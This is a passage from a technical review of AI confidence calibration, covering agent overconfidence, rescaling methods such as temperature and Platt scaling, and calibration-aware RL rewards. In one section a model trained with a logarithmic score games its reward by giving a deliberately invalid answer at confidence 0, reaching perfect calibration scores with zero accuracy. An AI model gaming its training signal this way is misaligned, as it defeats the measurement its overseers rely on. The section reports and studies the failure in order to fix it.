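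Every model was overconfident. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The final estimates separated successes from failures significantly better than the first ones in four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. For the Sonnet models, AUROC, which measures this separation, improved early on and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but later reached similar levels on tasks they would fail. Models with extra training in reasoning did no better than the rest.

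Claude's confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The main difference may be who gave the estimate, since an agent that has spent forty steps on a solution might judge it more favorably than a newcomer reading the record. But the studies also used different Claude models, tasks and prompts. The newcomer's prompt suggested looking for signs of confusion.

On other kinds of work, later estimates can be much better than early ones. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web to answer hard research questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of that confidence was about 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the last step. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the steps, final confidence was 15 points higher for correct answers and 6 points lower for wrong ones.

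Li and colleagues attribute the weak early estimates to "path switching". Agents often abandon a line of search, so an estimate made while pursuing it has little bearing on the final answer. Confidence did correlate more strongly with correctness after the last switch, but those steps also come later, when the agent has more evidence, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The contrast with coding is easier to understand, because a search agent can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, whereas a patch can look right and still fail tests that the coding agent has never seen.

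### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience improves the estimates. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result, and all earlier contracts stayed in its context. The experiment used 512 sequences of nine contracts. For most of the models, the tasks came from a shared pool of 271 that all of these models had solved and 193 that none of them had, mixed so that the chance of success was 50%.

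Some models became less confident with experience, but at the ninth contract every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 changed its decisions more than its estimates, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers. Its profit rose although its AUROC did not. Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, but a model that accepts half of them and succeeds on 70% of those earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 20 cents, per offer. A model that is mediocre at ranking contracts can therefore still profit if it declines enough of them.

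To judge whether the decisions were rational, Barkan and colleagues looked for the confidence threshold p above which a model accepts. At that threshold the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so with current winnings w and a utility function u,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a threshold of 0.7 at zero winnings gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar would count more than twice as much as gaining one. The models followed their thresholds quite consistently, and the resulting utilities always increased with profit. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models were averse to risk, that their decisions were roughly rational given their stated estimates, and that overconfidence led to their poor choices.

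The same thresholds could have another explanation. If a model succeeds on only half the contracts it gives a 70% chance of success, then 70% is the correct break-even point for someone indifferent to risk. A model that has learned to discount its own estimates would therefore make the same choices as a loss-averse one. The model also wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, which would tend to make the two agree.

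### Small and large models on terminal tasks

In the contract experiment and in a separate test on 1,140 short Python tasks, the models had to answer without hidden reasoning, because they might otherwise have solved the problem before estimating. All the models were overconfident on the short tasks too, though each successive Claude model was less so. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large open model, GLM-5.2, with two models of 9 billion parameters on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. One benchmark, TBLite, has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89. Each model gave five estimates of its chance of success on each task, based only on the task description. The researchers averaged these estimates and compared them with the results of up to 32 attempts at the task, which measure the true chance of success much better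 than a single attempt does.

| Benchmark | Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell further. GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21, which is slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 it would have got by always reporting its average success rate.

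Two tasks show how uneven the estimates were. On one, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the other, Qwen3.5-9B made a reasonable prediction of 18% and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, but when it reviewed those attempts afterwards, it scored 31 of them as successes.

Review still worked better than choosing at random. For each TBLite task, the models had to pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B picked a correct attempt 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 did so 65% of the time. A random choice would have been correct 42% of the time and a perfect judge's choice 85%.

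### Newer frontier models

Cuadron and Gupta tested how well ten models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review code. Each model had to accept or reject 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, and on average the verdicts were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models made the opposite mistake and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Newer models therefore do not all overrate finished work, but the stricter ones were little better at telling right code from wrong. The test was hard because all the wrong code came from agents that had submitted it as finished.

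Forecasts of working time have a similar weakness. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long they would take to rebuild various programs. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and took 17.5, while Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 and took 85. Opus 4.8's average forecast was close, but both models' forecasts varied little between programs. When a program took ten times longer, GPT-5.5's forecast was typically only about 1.5 times longer, and Opus 4.8's about 1.7 times.

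### How well the explanations hold up

Agents may be overconfident because they rarely find out whether they succeeded. The contract experiment partly supports this explanation, because seeing results lowered some models' confidence. But it had no control group that saw earlier contracts without their results, and feedback did little to improve the ranking of tasks. Barkan's agents remained overconfident even though they could run code, and Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of submitting wrong code. An external message that verification had failed, with no further detail, helped more. It raised the share of newly failing tests that agents repaired at the next request from between 8% and 30% to between 28% and 60%, depending on the model. This shows that an independent check can improve agents' work, but the experiment did not measure its effect on their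 confidence.

Commitment to a plan can't be the whole cause, since estimates were far too high before any work began, but it might explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident as they went on. Testing this would require showing the same unfinished work to the agent that produced it and to a fresh copy, with the same prompt. Kaddour and colleagues did test whether models favor their own patches, with a sample of 25. GPT gave its own patches 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches also succeeded more often in the main experiment, so the reviewers may have been responding to quality.

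Models may also have had too little training on predicting their own success. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks, had a 16-point smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on TBLite. But most of that reduction came from a success rate 13 points higher, since its average estimate was only 3 points lower. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the estimate fell by about 7 points and the success rate rose by 10.

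*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter agent in simulated household tasks and rewarded it when its confidence matched the final outcome. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC over the first three steps rose by between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format. The experiment used one small model and a single training run for each version of the reward. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

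## Tempering confidence after training

Hathidara changed the agent itself. It takes less work to leave the model unchanged and correct the confidence it reports. Researchers collect the model's confidences on questions with known answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a function that maps the reported confidences closer to the observed accuracy. They then apply the function to the confidence of every new answer. Tempering here means any rescaling fitted this way. The four standard methods differ mainly in the shape of the function.

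### Four ways to rescale a confidence

Temperature scaling works on log-odds. A confidence c has log-odds of log(c/(1 − c)), which is 0 at 0.50, 2.2 at 0.90 and 3.9 at 0.98. The method divides the log-odds by a positive number T and converts the result back into a confidence:

new confidence = σ( log(c/(1 − c)) / T ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues choose the T that minimises log loss on held-out answers. Log loss is the average of −log(new confidence) for right answers and −log(1 − new confidence) for wrong ones. Unlike binned calibration error, it is a proper scoring rule. Fitting takes a fraction of a second because T is the only number to find.

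For lettered options, temperature scaling divides each option's logit by T. The most probable option stays the most probable, so accuracy doesn't change. As T grows, the confidence in the chosen option approaches 1/K for K options, or 0.25 for four. A single stated confidence above 0.5, however, stays above 0.5 no matter how large T is.

The same formula also controls the randomness of text generation, a use that *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes from temperature scaling. Users set the sampling temperature by hand to make text more or less varied, and it changes which tokens the model writes. In temperature scaling, T is calculated from graded answers and normally changes only the reported confidence. A chatbot's sampling temperature of 0.7 therefore has no bearing on how much its confidence needs correcting.

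A stated confidence of 1.00 has infinite log-odds, which stay infinite when divided by any temperature T. Researchers therefore have to clip it to a value slightly below 1, and the value they choose affects the result. With T = 2, a confidence of 1.00 becomes 0.91 if they clip it to 0.99, and 0.97 if they clip it to 0.999. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case, a model trained with a correctness-only reward. The best T for this model on medical exam questions was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences between 0.5 and 1 into a range from 0.50 to 0.62. The upper end of 0.62 implies that 1.00 was clipped to about 10⁻¹⁰ below 1. With the same T, a stated 0.99 becomes 0.52, and only values extremely close to 1.00 come near 0.62. The size of T therefore reflects the clip as well as the model's overconfidence.

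Platt scaling adds an intercept:

new confidence = σ( a × log(c/(1 − c)) + b ).

The slope a plays the same role as 1/T in temperature scaling. The intercept b shifts all the log-odds up or down, so Platt scaling can move a confidence of 0.90 below 0.5. Fitting a and b by minimizing log loss makes the average new confidence equal the accuracy on the fitting data, which temperature scaling does not guarantee. Platt scaling still assumes a particular S-shaped curve, and its slope can be negative if higher confidence goes with lower accuracy.

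Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. If a group of answers has lower accuracy than the less confident group before it, the method pools the two and gives both the same value. It works directly on confidences, so it needs no clipping, but it needs more data than Platt scaling and creates ties between answers that had different confidences.

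Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy of its bin. It has one parameter per bin and makes no assumption about how accuracy changes from bin to bin. However, each value depends only on the answers in that bin, so the correction is noisy when a bin has few answers and unavailable when it has none.

### A model that one temperature repairs

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to 80 answers and gets 60 right, then assigns 0.98 to another 80 and gets 70 right. Its accuracy is 0.75 in the first group and 0.875 in the second, so it is overconfident by 15 and 10.5 percentage points, respectively.

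Dividing log-odds by 2 is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, a confidence of 0.75. A confidence of 0.98 has odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, a confidence of 0.875. Both groups are now perfectly calibrated, and the average log loss has fallen from 0.58 to 0.47. No other T would give a lower log loss on these answers.

AUROC is 0.60 before and after tempering, so the model's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, it now matches the accuracy of each group.

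### The twenty answers, where it fails

For the twenty answers from the earlier sections, setting T = 2 lowers average confidence from 0.80 to 0.70, which matches the model's accuracy to two decimals. But ACE stays at 0.19 and AUROC at 0.56, and the five-bin ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.19.

The model was overconfident at 0.98 and underconfident at 0.82, but T = 2 lowers both confidences. The gap shrinks from 0.38 to 0.28 for the group that started at 0.98 and grows from 0.18 to 0.32 for the group that started at 0.82. The five-bin ECE rises because the two groups no longer share a bin, so their errors stop cancelling. Log loss is lowest at a T of about 2.75, but this doesn't reduce ACE either, and it lowers average confidence to 0.66.

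The other methods treat the same answers quite differently:

| Original confidence | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Platt scaling | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Histogram binning, ten bins | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

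The table scores isotonic regression and histogram binning on the same answers used to fit them, so their apparent improvement to the ranking may not carry over to new answers. Histogram binning moves the most confident answers below those at 0.82 and 0.90 based on five answers. If the model's true accuracy at 0.98 is higher than 0.60, this correction will make the ranking of new answers worse.

Temperature scaling can't change how answers rank by confidence, because its function is strictly increasing. If one answer has higher confidence than another before rescaling, it still does afterwards, so AUROC, which depends only on these comparisons, doesn't change. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves the slightly broader result that any group of answers a user could select with a threshold on the new confidence could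 also have been selected with a threshold on the old one. This also holds for Platt scaling when its slope is positive. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) notes that these methods depend on higher confidence already going with higher accuracy.

The proof covers functions of a single confidence, but rescaling the logits of several lettered options can change how answers rank by confidence, and so can raise or lower AUROC. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.60, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13, and splits its probability 0.55 to 0.45 between the two options of another. With T = 2, its confidence in the first answer falls to 0.41 and in the second to about 0.52, so their order reverses.

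Shen also proves that if every stated confidence is above 0.5 and the model is right less than half the time, temperature scaling leaves an ECE of more than 0.5 minus the accuracy. These conditions are common among small models. Shen tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on TruthfulQA. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and test, the best temperature was 100, the highest value the search allowed. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

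### How the methods compare on language models

In the 2017 experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling was usually the best method for image classifiers. For a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. Results for the stated confidence of language models look different. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted each method on half of the graded answers and measured ECE on the other half:

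| Model and questions | Original | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

PopQA and NQOpen ask for short factual answers without offering options. Large errors remain on both after temperature scaling, as one would expect if these small models were right well under half the time. On MMLU, where the original error was much smaller, one temperature was enough. The increase from 0.176 to 0.232 with histogram binning is odd, since the method should do reasonably well when both halves contain similar questions. Too few answers in some bins, or the treatment of round numbers on a bin boundary, might explain it.

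Platt scaling also did well in other settings. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that Platt scaling was consistently competitive, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. Histogram binning and isotonic regression gave ECE values within about 0.03 of Platt scaling's. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which uses corrected confidences to choose hedging phrases for an answer, found Platt scaling better than the other three methods.

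Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of Shen's 22 combinations and tied in a seventh, although the accompanying text describes Platt scaling and isotonic regression as better throughout. Platt scaling had its largest advantages on models that were usually wrong. Shen chose the temperature by minimizing ECE rather than log loss, which may have slightly favored temperature scaling on this measure. Isotonic regression had about the same ECE as Platt scaling, but it reduced the average number of distinct confidence values from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases it left only one value, so confidence could no longer be used to tell answers apart.

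Platt scaling is therefore the better default for stated confidence. Its intercept adds one parameter and matters most where overconfidence is worst.

Rescaling is also a useful baseline for more demanding methods. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a related method called beta calibration to both a model and modified versions of it, which shows whether a modification still helps once every version has been rescaled.

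### Temperatures that vary

A single T applies the same correction to every answer, but two methods from 2024 let the correction vary. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues trained an extra network layer that reads the model's activations and predicts a separate temperature for each token. They fitted it on general instructions and responses unrelated to their tests. Training favored high confidence in the model's most probable token when it matched the response, and equal probabilities for all tokens when it didn't.

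Adaptive temperatures reduced Llama-2-7b-Chat's ECE from 0.298 to 0.125 on MMLU and from 0.507 to 0.197 on TruthfulQA. A single temperature reduced it to 0.270 on MMLU and 0.492 on TruthfulQA. Much of the adaptive version's advantage came from its training objective. When it was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, as the single temperature was, its ECE on MMLU was 0.226. The single temperature was also at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted it on the tokens of general text instead of on graded answers to similar questions.

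Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predicted one temperature for each task. Their network reads the model's activations for a set of ungraded questions, predicts a temperature from each, and averages them. It learns to do this from other tasks for which graded answers exist. The researchers tested it on each of the 57 MMLU subjects after training on the other 56. The average ECE of Llama-2-Chat 7B was:

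| Correction | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.260 |
| One T fitted on the other subjects | 0.119 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 |
| A separate T fitted on each subject's own graded answers | 0.062 |

Thermometer came close to the result obtained with graded answers from the subject itself. Its advantage over a single shared T was clear only on MMLU. On a more varied set of 23 tasks, the difference between the two was within noise, and on free-text answers ECE was 0.065 with Thermometer and 0.071 with the shared T. Averaging the temperature over a task's questions gave slightly better calibration than using a separate temperature for each question.

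More recent work also favors simpler corrections. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, sampled ten responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured sample agreement. They compared the usual temperature of 1 with one fitted T, adaptive temperatures for each token, and a form of Platt scaling with two parameters for every token in the vocabulary. The ACE of Llama-3.1-8B was:

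| Questions | T = 1 | One fitted T | Adaptive | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.084 | 0.078 |
| Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.057 | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.043 |

On SQuAD, where the model reads a passage that contains the answer, there was little error to correct. Lamb and colleagues argue that adaptive temperatures fit words that carry little meaning, while a single T has to suit the whole answer. This result is compatible with the gains on MMLU in 2024, because confidence there came from the probabilities of lettered options, whereas here it came from agreement among sampled answers. Platt scaling did poorly here, but it had to learn two numbers for each of many thousands of tokens, so its result doesn't count against the two-parameter version for stated confidence.

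In this experiment, the fitted T was also the sampling temperature, so it changed which answers the model gave. It could therefore improve the ranking, which a T applied to finished confidences could not do. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.766 to 0.853.

### How many graded answers a fit needs

The number of parameters sets a rough minimum for the number of held-out examples. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which recombines the logits of all classes. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, but they had only 5,000 held-out images for fitting. Matrix scaling raised the network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while a single temperature lowered it to 1.3%.

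Fitting a single temperature takes far less data. In the Thermometer experiments, a temperature fitted on a subject's own graded answers worked better than the one Thermometer predicted once about 30 answers were available. With fewer answers, Thermometer's prediction, which draws on other subjects, worked better.

Even a perfect recalibration function can't remove the sampling error in the graded answers. If a model is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 answers has a standard error of about 3 points, which carries over to the fitted confidences. Histogram binning splits the answers into smaller groups, and with ten bins of 20 answers each, the standard error in a bin is about 10 points.

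Rescaling can harm a model that is already well calibrated. Shen fitted three correction functions on 200 answers each. Qwen2.5-14B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023 on the science questions before correction, and all three functions raised it, to between 0.028 and 0.033. Guo and colleagues tried six corrections on a news article classifier with an initial ECE of 0.85%, and five of them, including temperature scaling, raised it. A few hundred graded answers are enough to correct an error of 20 percentage points, but too few to correct an error of 2 points.

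### New subjects and new models

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out answers and future questions come from the same distribution. This rarely stays true for long with language models, because users keep asking about new things.

In the MMLU experiment, a temperature fitted on other subjects reduced ECE about 70% as much as one fitted on the subject's own graded answers. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback on several different tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could correct.

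Shen found that the temperature T transferred much less well between tests for stated confidence. The best T for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Using the science-question T on TruthfulQA would have left the model's confidence almost uncorrected, with an ECE of about 0.21 instead of 0.08. For Gemma3-4B, the two values were 3.24 and 57.8. Across the 14 model-test combinations that a temperature could correct, the average ECE was 0.157 with one T for everything, 0.155 with one T per test, and 0.072 with a separate T for each model and test.

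TruthfulQA is a severe test of transfer because its questions are designed to attract wrong answers. The source of confidence may also matter. The probabilities of lettered options tend to spread out when a question is hard, so part of the adjustment happens before any rescaling, whereas stated confidence hardly changes. In Shen's experiments, median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, so the correction had to account for the whole difference in accuracy.

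The same pattern suggests that a Platt function fitted to one model could make a more accurate replacement underconfident. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B was right 69% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 79%. If the two state similar confidences, a function fitted to the smaller model would make the larger one underconfident by about 9 points. In Thermometer, temperatures predicted from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. This is somewhat reassuring, but those models were released together and trained in similar ways. Neither study fitted a function to one version of a model and tested it on its successor.

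Lamb and colleagues fit a new T for every model and dataset, and argue that this is no more demanding than other routine adaptation. A precaution that takes less work is to grade a fresh sample after each change and compare average confidence with accuracy. With 200 answers, this check would detect a gap of 6 or 7 points fairly reliably, but it would miss overconfidence on some answers that is cancelled out by underconfidence on others.

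### Tempering by prompt

A prompt can also lower confidence, for example by having the model list reasons why its answer may be wrong before it states a number. This needs no graded answers, and unlike a fixed function, it can adjust the confidence of each answer separately. If the model finds better objections to its wrong answers than to its right ones, the ranking of answers by confidence also improves.

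However, the size of the change isn't based on the model's accuracy. If the prompt lowered all twenty confidences in the running example by 0.10, ACE would fall from 0.19 to 0.14 and AUROC would stay at 0.56. Kaddour and colleagues' bug-hunting prompt had much the same effect on GPT-5.2-Codex. Tian and colleagues' four-guess prompt worked better.

Rewording the request for a confidence estimate achieves little. Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test with a different prompt on three models whose accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. Their median stated confidence remained between 0.90 and 0.95, and AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.58. The new prompt did not ask for reasons against the answer, so the result does not show whether asking for them would help. In the Thermometer experiments, asking models to state their confidence gave an ECE of 0.315, worse than the 0.260 of the uncorrected option probabilities.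 Combining several stated confidences reduced this to 0.202, still far above the ECE achieved with a fitted temperature.

Researchers can combine prompting and rescaling by choosing the prompt first. They can compare prompts by AUROC on graded answers, keep the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones, and then fit Platt scaling to its confidences. If they later change the prompt, they have to refit the scaling, because the same stated confidence may then correspond to a different accuracy.

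## Training a model to report calibrated confidence

Rescaling can correct the overall level of a model's confidence, but it helps little when that confidence barely differs between right and wrong answers. Further training might do more if the reward depends on the stated confidence as well as the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a reward in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

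### The RLCR reward

The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it and then states a confidence q. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
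| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Stating a confidence of 1 instead of 0.9 gains 0.01 when the answer is right and loses 0.19 when it is wrong, so it improves the expected score only if the answer has more than a 95% chance of being right.

Now suppose that the answer has a chance p of being right. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores best with an honest report, which earns p² on average. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns an average of 0.36 by stating 0.6, but only 0.20 by stating 1. With an 80% chance, an honest report earns 0.64. Because p² rises with p, the model gains nothing by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right but easier to calibrate.

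Over a set of questions, the average reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. For the twenty answers from the earlier sections, it would be 0.70 − 0.209, or 0.491. If the model had stated each group's observed accuracy (0.40, 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60) as its confidence, the average reward would have been 0.54. A reward based only on correctness would be 0.70 in both cases.

The square also changes how much an improvement adds to the expected reward. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. A correctness-only reward would add 0.10 each time. RLCR thus rewards a model less for improving on questions it usually fails. Wild guesses also earn almost no expected reward under RLCR, but encouraging the model to decline takes a separate reward for abstaining.

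### Why a logarithmic score can backfire

The logarithmic score used in pretraining is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but using it in its place can favor deliberately wrong answers. The reward would be 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported confidence. Honest reporting is still best for any given answer, but the model also chooses which answer to give. If it has a 50% chance of being right and reports that honestly, its average reward is 0.5 + log 0.5, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, which is better than the average for an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

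A larger bonus for right answers would lower this break-even point but could not remove it. Damani and colleagues prove that honest reports of better answers always earn at least as much only if

(penalty when right) − (penalty when wrong) ≤ bonus for a right answer,

at every honestly stated confidence p. For the squared error, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is large enough.

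In an artificial task designed to test this, the model saw up to five draws from a set of five numbers with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. When trained with the squared error, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. Its accuracy was 0%, but its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.

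The same failure did not occur on ordinary questions. On a question-answering task, the logarithmic version got 59.5% right with an ECE of 0.07, while the squared-error version got 62.1% right. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and model size. The prompt may also have mattered. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes produces, and the prompt in the artificial task introduced the behavior by giving the model the option to answer −1 with a confidence of 0.

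When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness term and rewarded a model already trained for accuracy only on its Brier score, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell to zero. Applying that reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence, so that it could not change the answers, preserved an accuracy of 62.0% and gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08.

### Results with RLCR

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not been through reinforcement learning, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues gave the model eight paragraphs with each of 20,000 training questions. They had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so that some questions came with too little information to answer them. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions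 and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
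| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the correctness-only reward, ECE equals the error rate in both halves of the table, as it would if the model claimed certainty every time. Training with this reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose by 23 points. ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that training raised the model's stated confidence, though the researchers asked the original and trained models for their confidence in slightly different ways.

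RLCR cut calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. This drop in ECE overstates the gain in useful information. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.621 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's Brier score of 0.21. On the other datasets, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 was less than half that of the model trained only on correctness, but still large.

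Results on a single unfamiliar dataset can mislead. The model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence regardless of the question, but it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because all methods got about 90% of the answers right.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

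In mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. The separate classifier did equally well on ECE and better on ranking, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched that AUROC only after a short round of supervised training on 500 analyses written with help from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This training also lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, often because the model found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding one line to the prompt raised that accuracy to 49.8%.

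On HotpotQA, the method also reduced ECE for other models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question and added up the confidences of the different answers, the total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

### Confidence values that the model never tries

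Three studies from September and October 2026 build on RLCR to address different weaknesses. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* traces one weakness to how the model states its confidence before training begins. On mathematics problems, three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their stated confidence was concentrated at the same high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

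Reinforcement learning of this kind samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. If the model states a particular confidence with probability π, the pressure to state it more often is

π × (average reward for that confidence − average reward overall).

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.40 in the other 1%. Stating 0.40 earns a much higher reward, but the factor π makes training push the model towards it about 25 times more weakly than if the model stated both values equally often. Even with 32 responses per question, the number Damani and colleagues used, 0.40 would appear in only about a quarter of the groups of responses.

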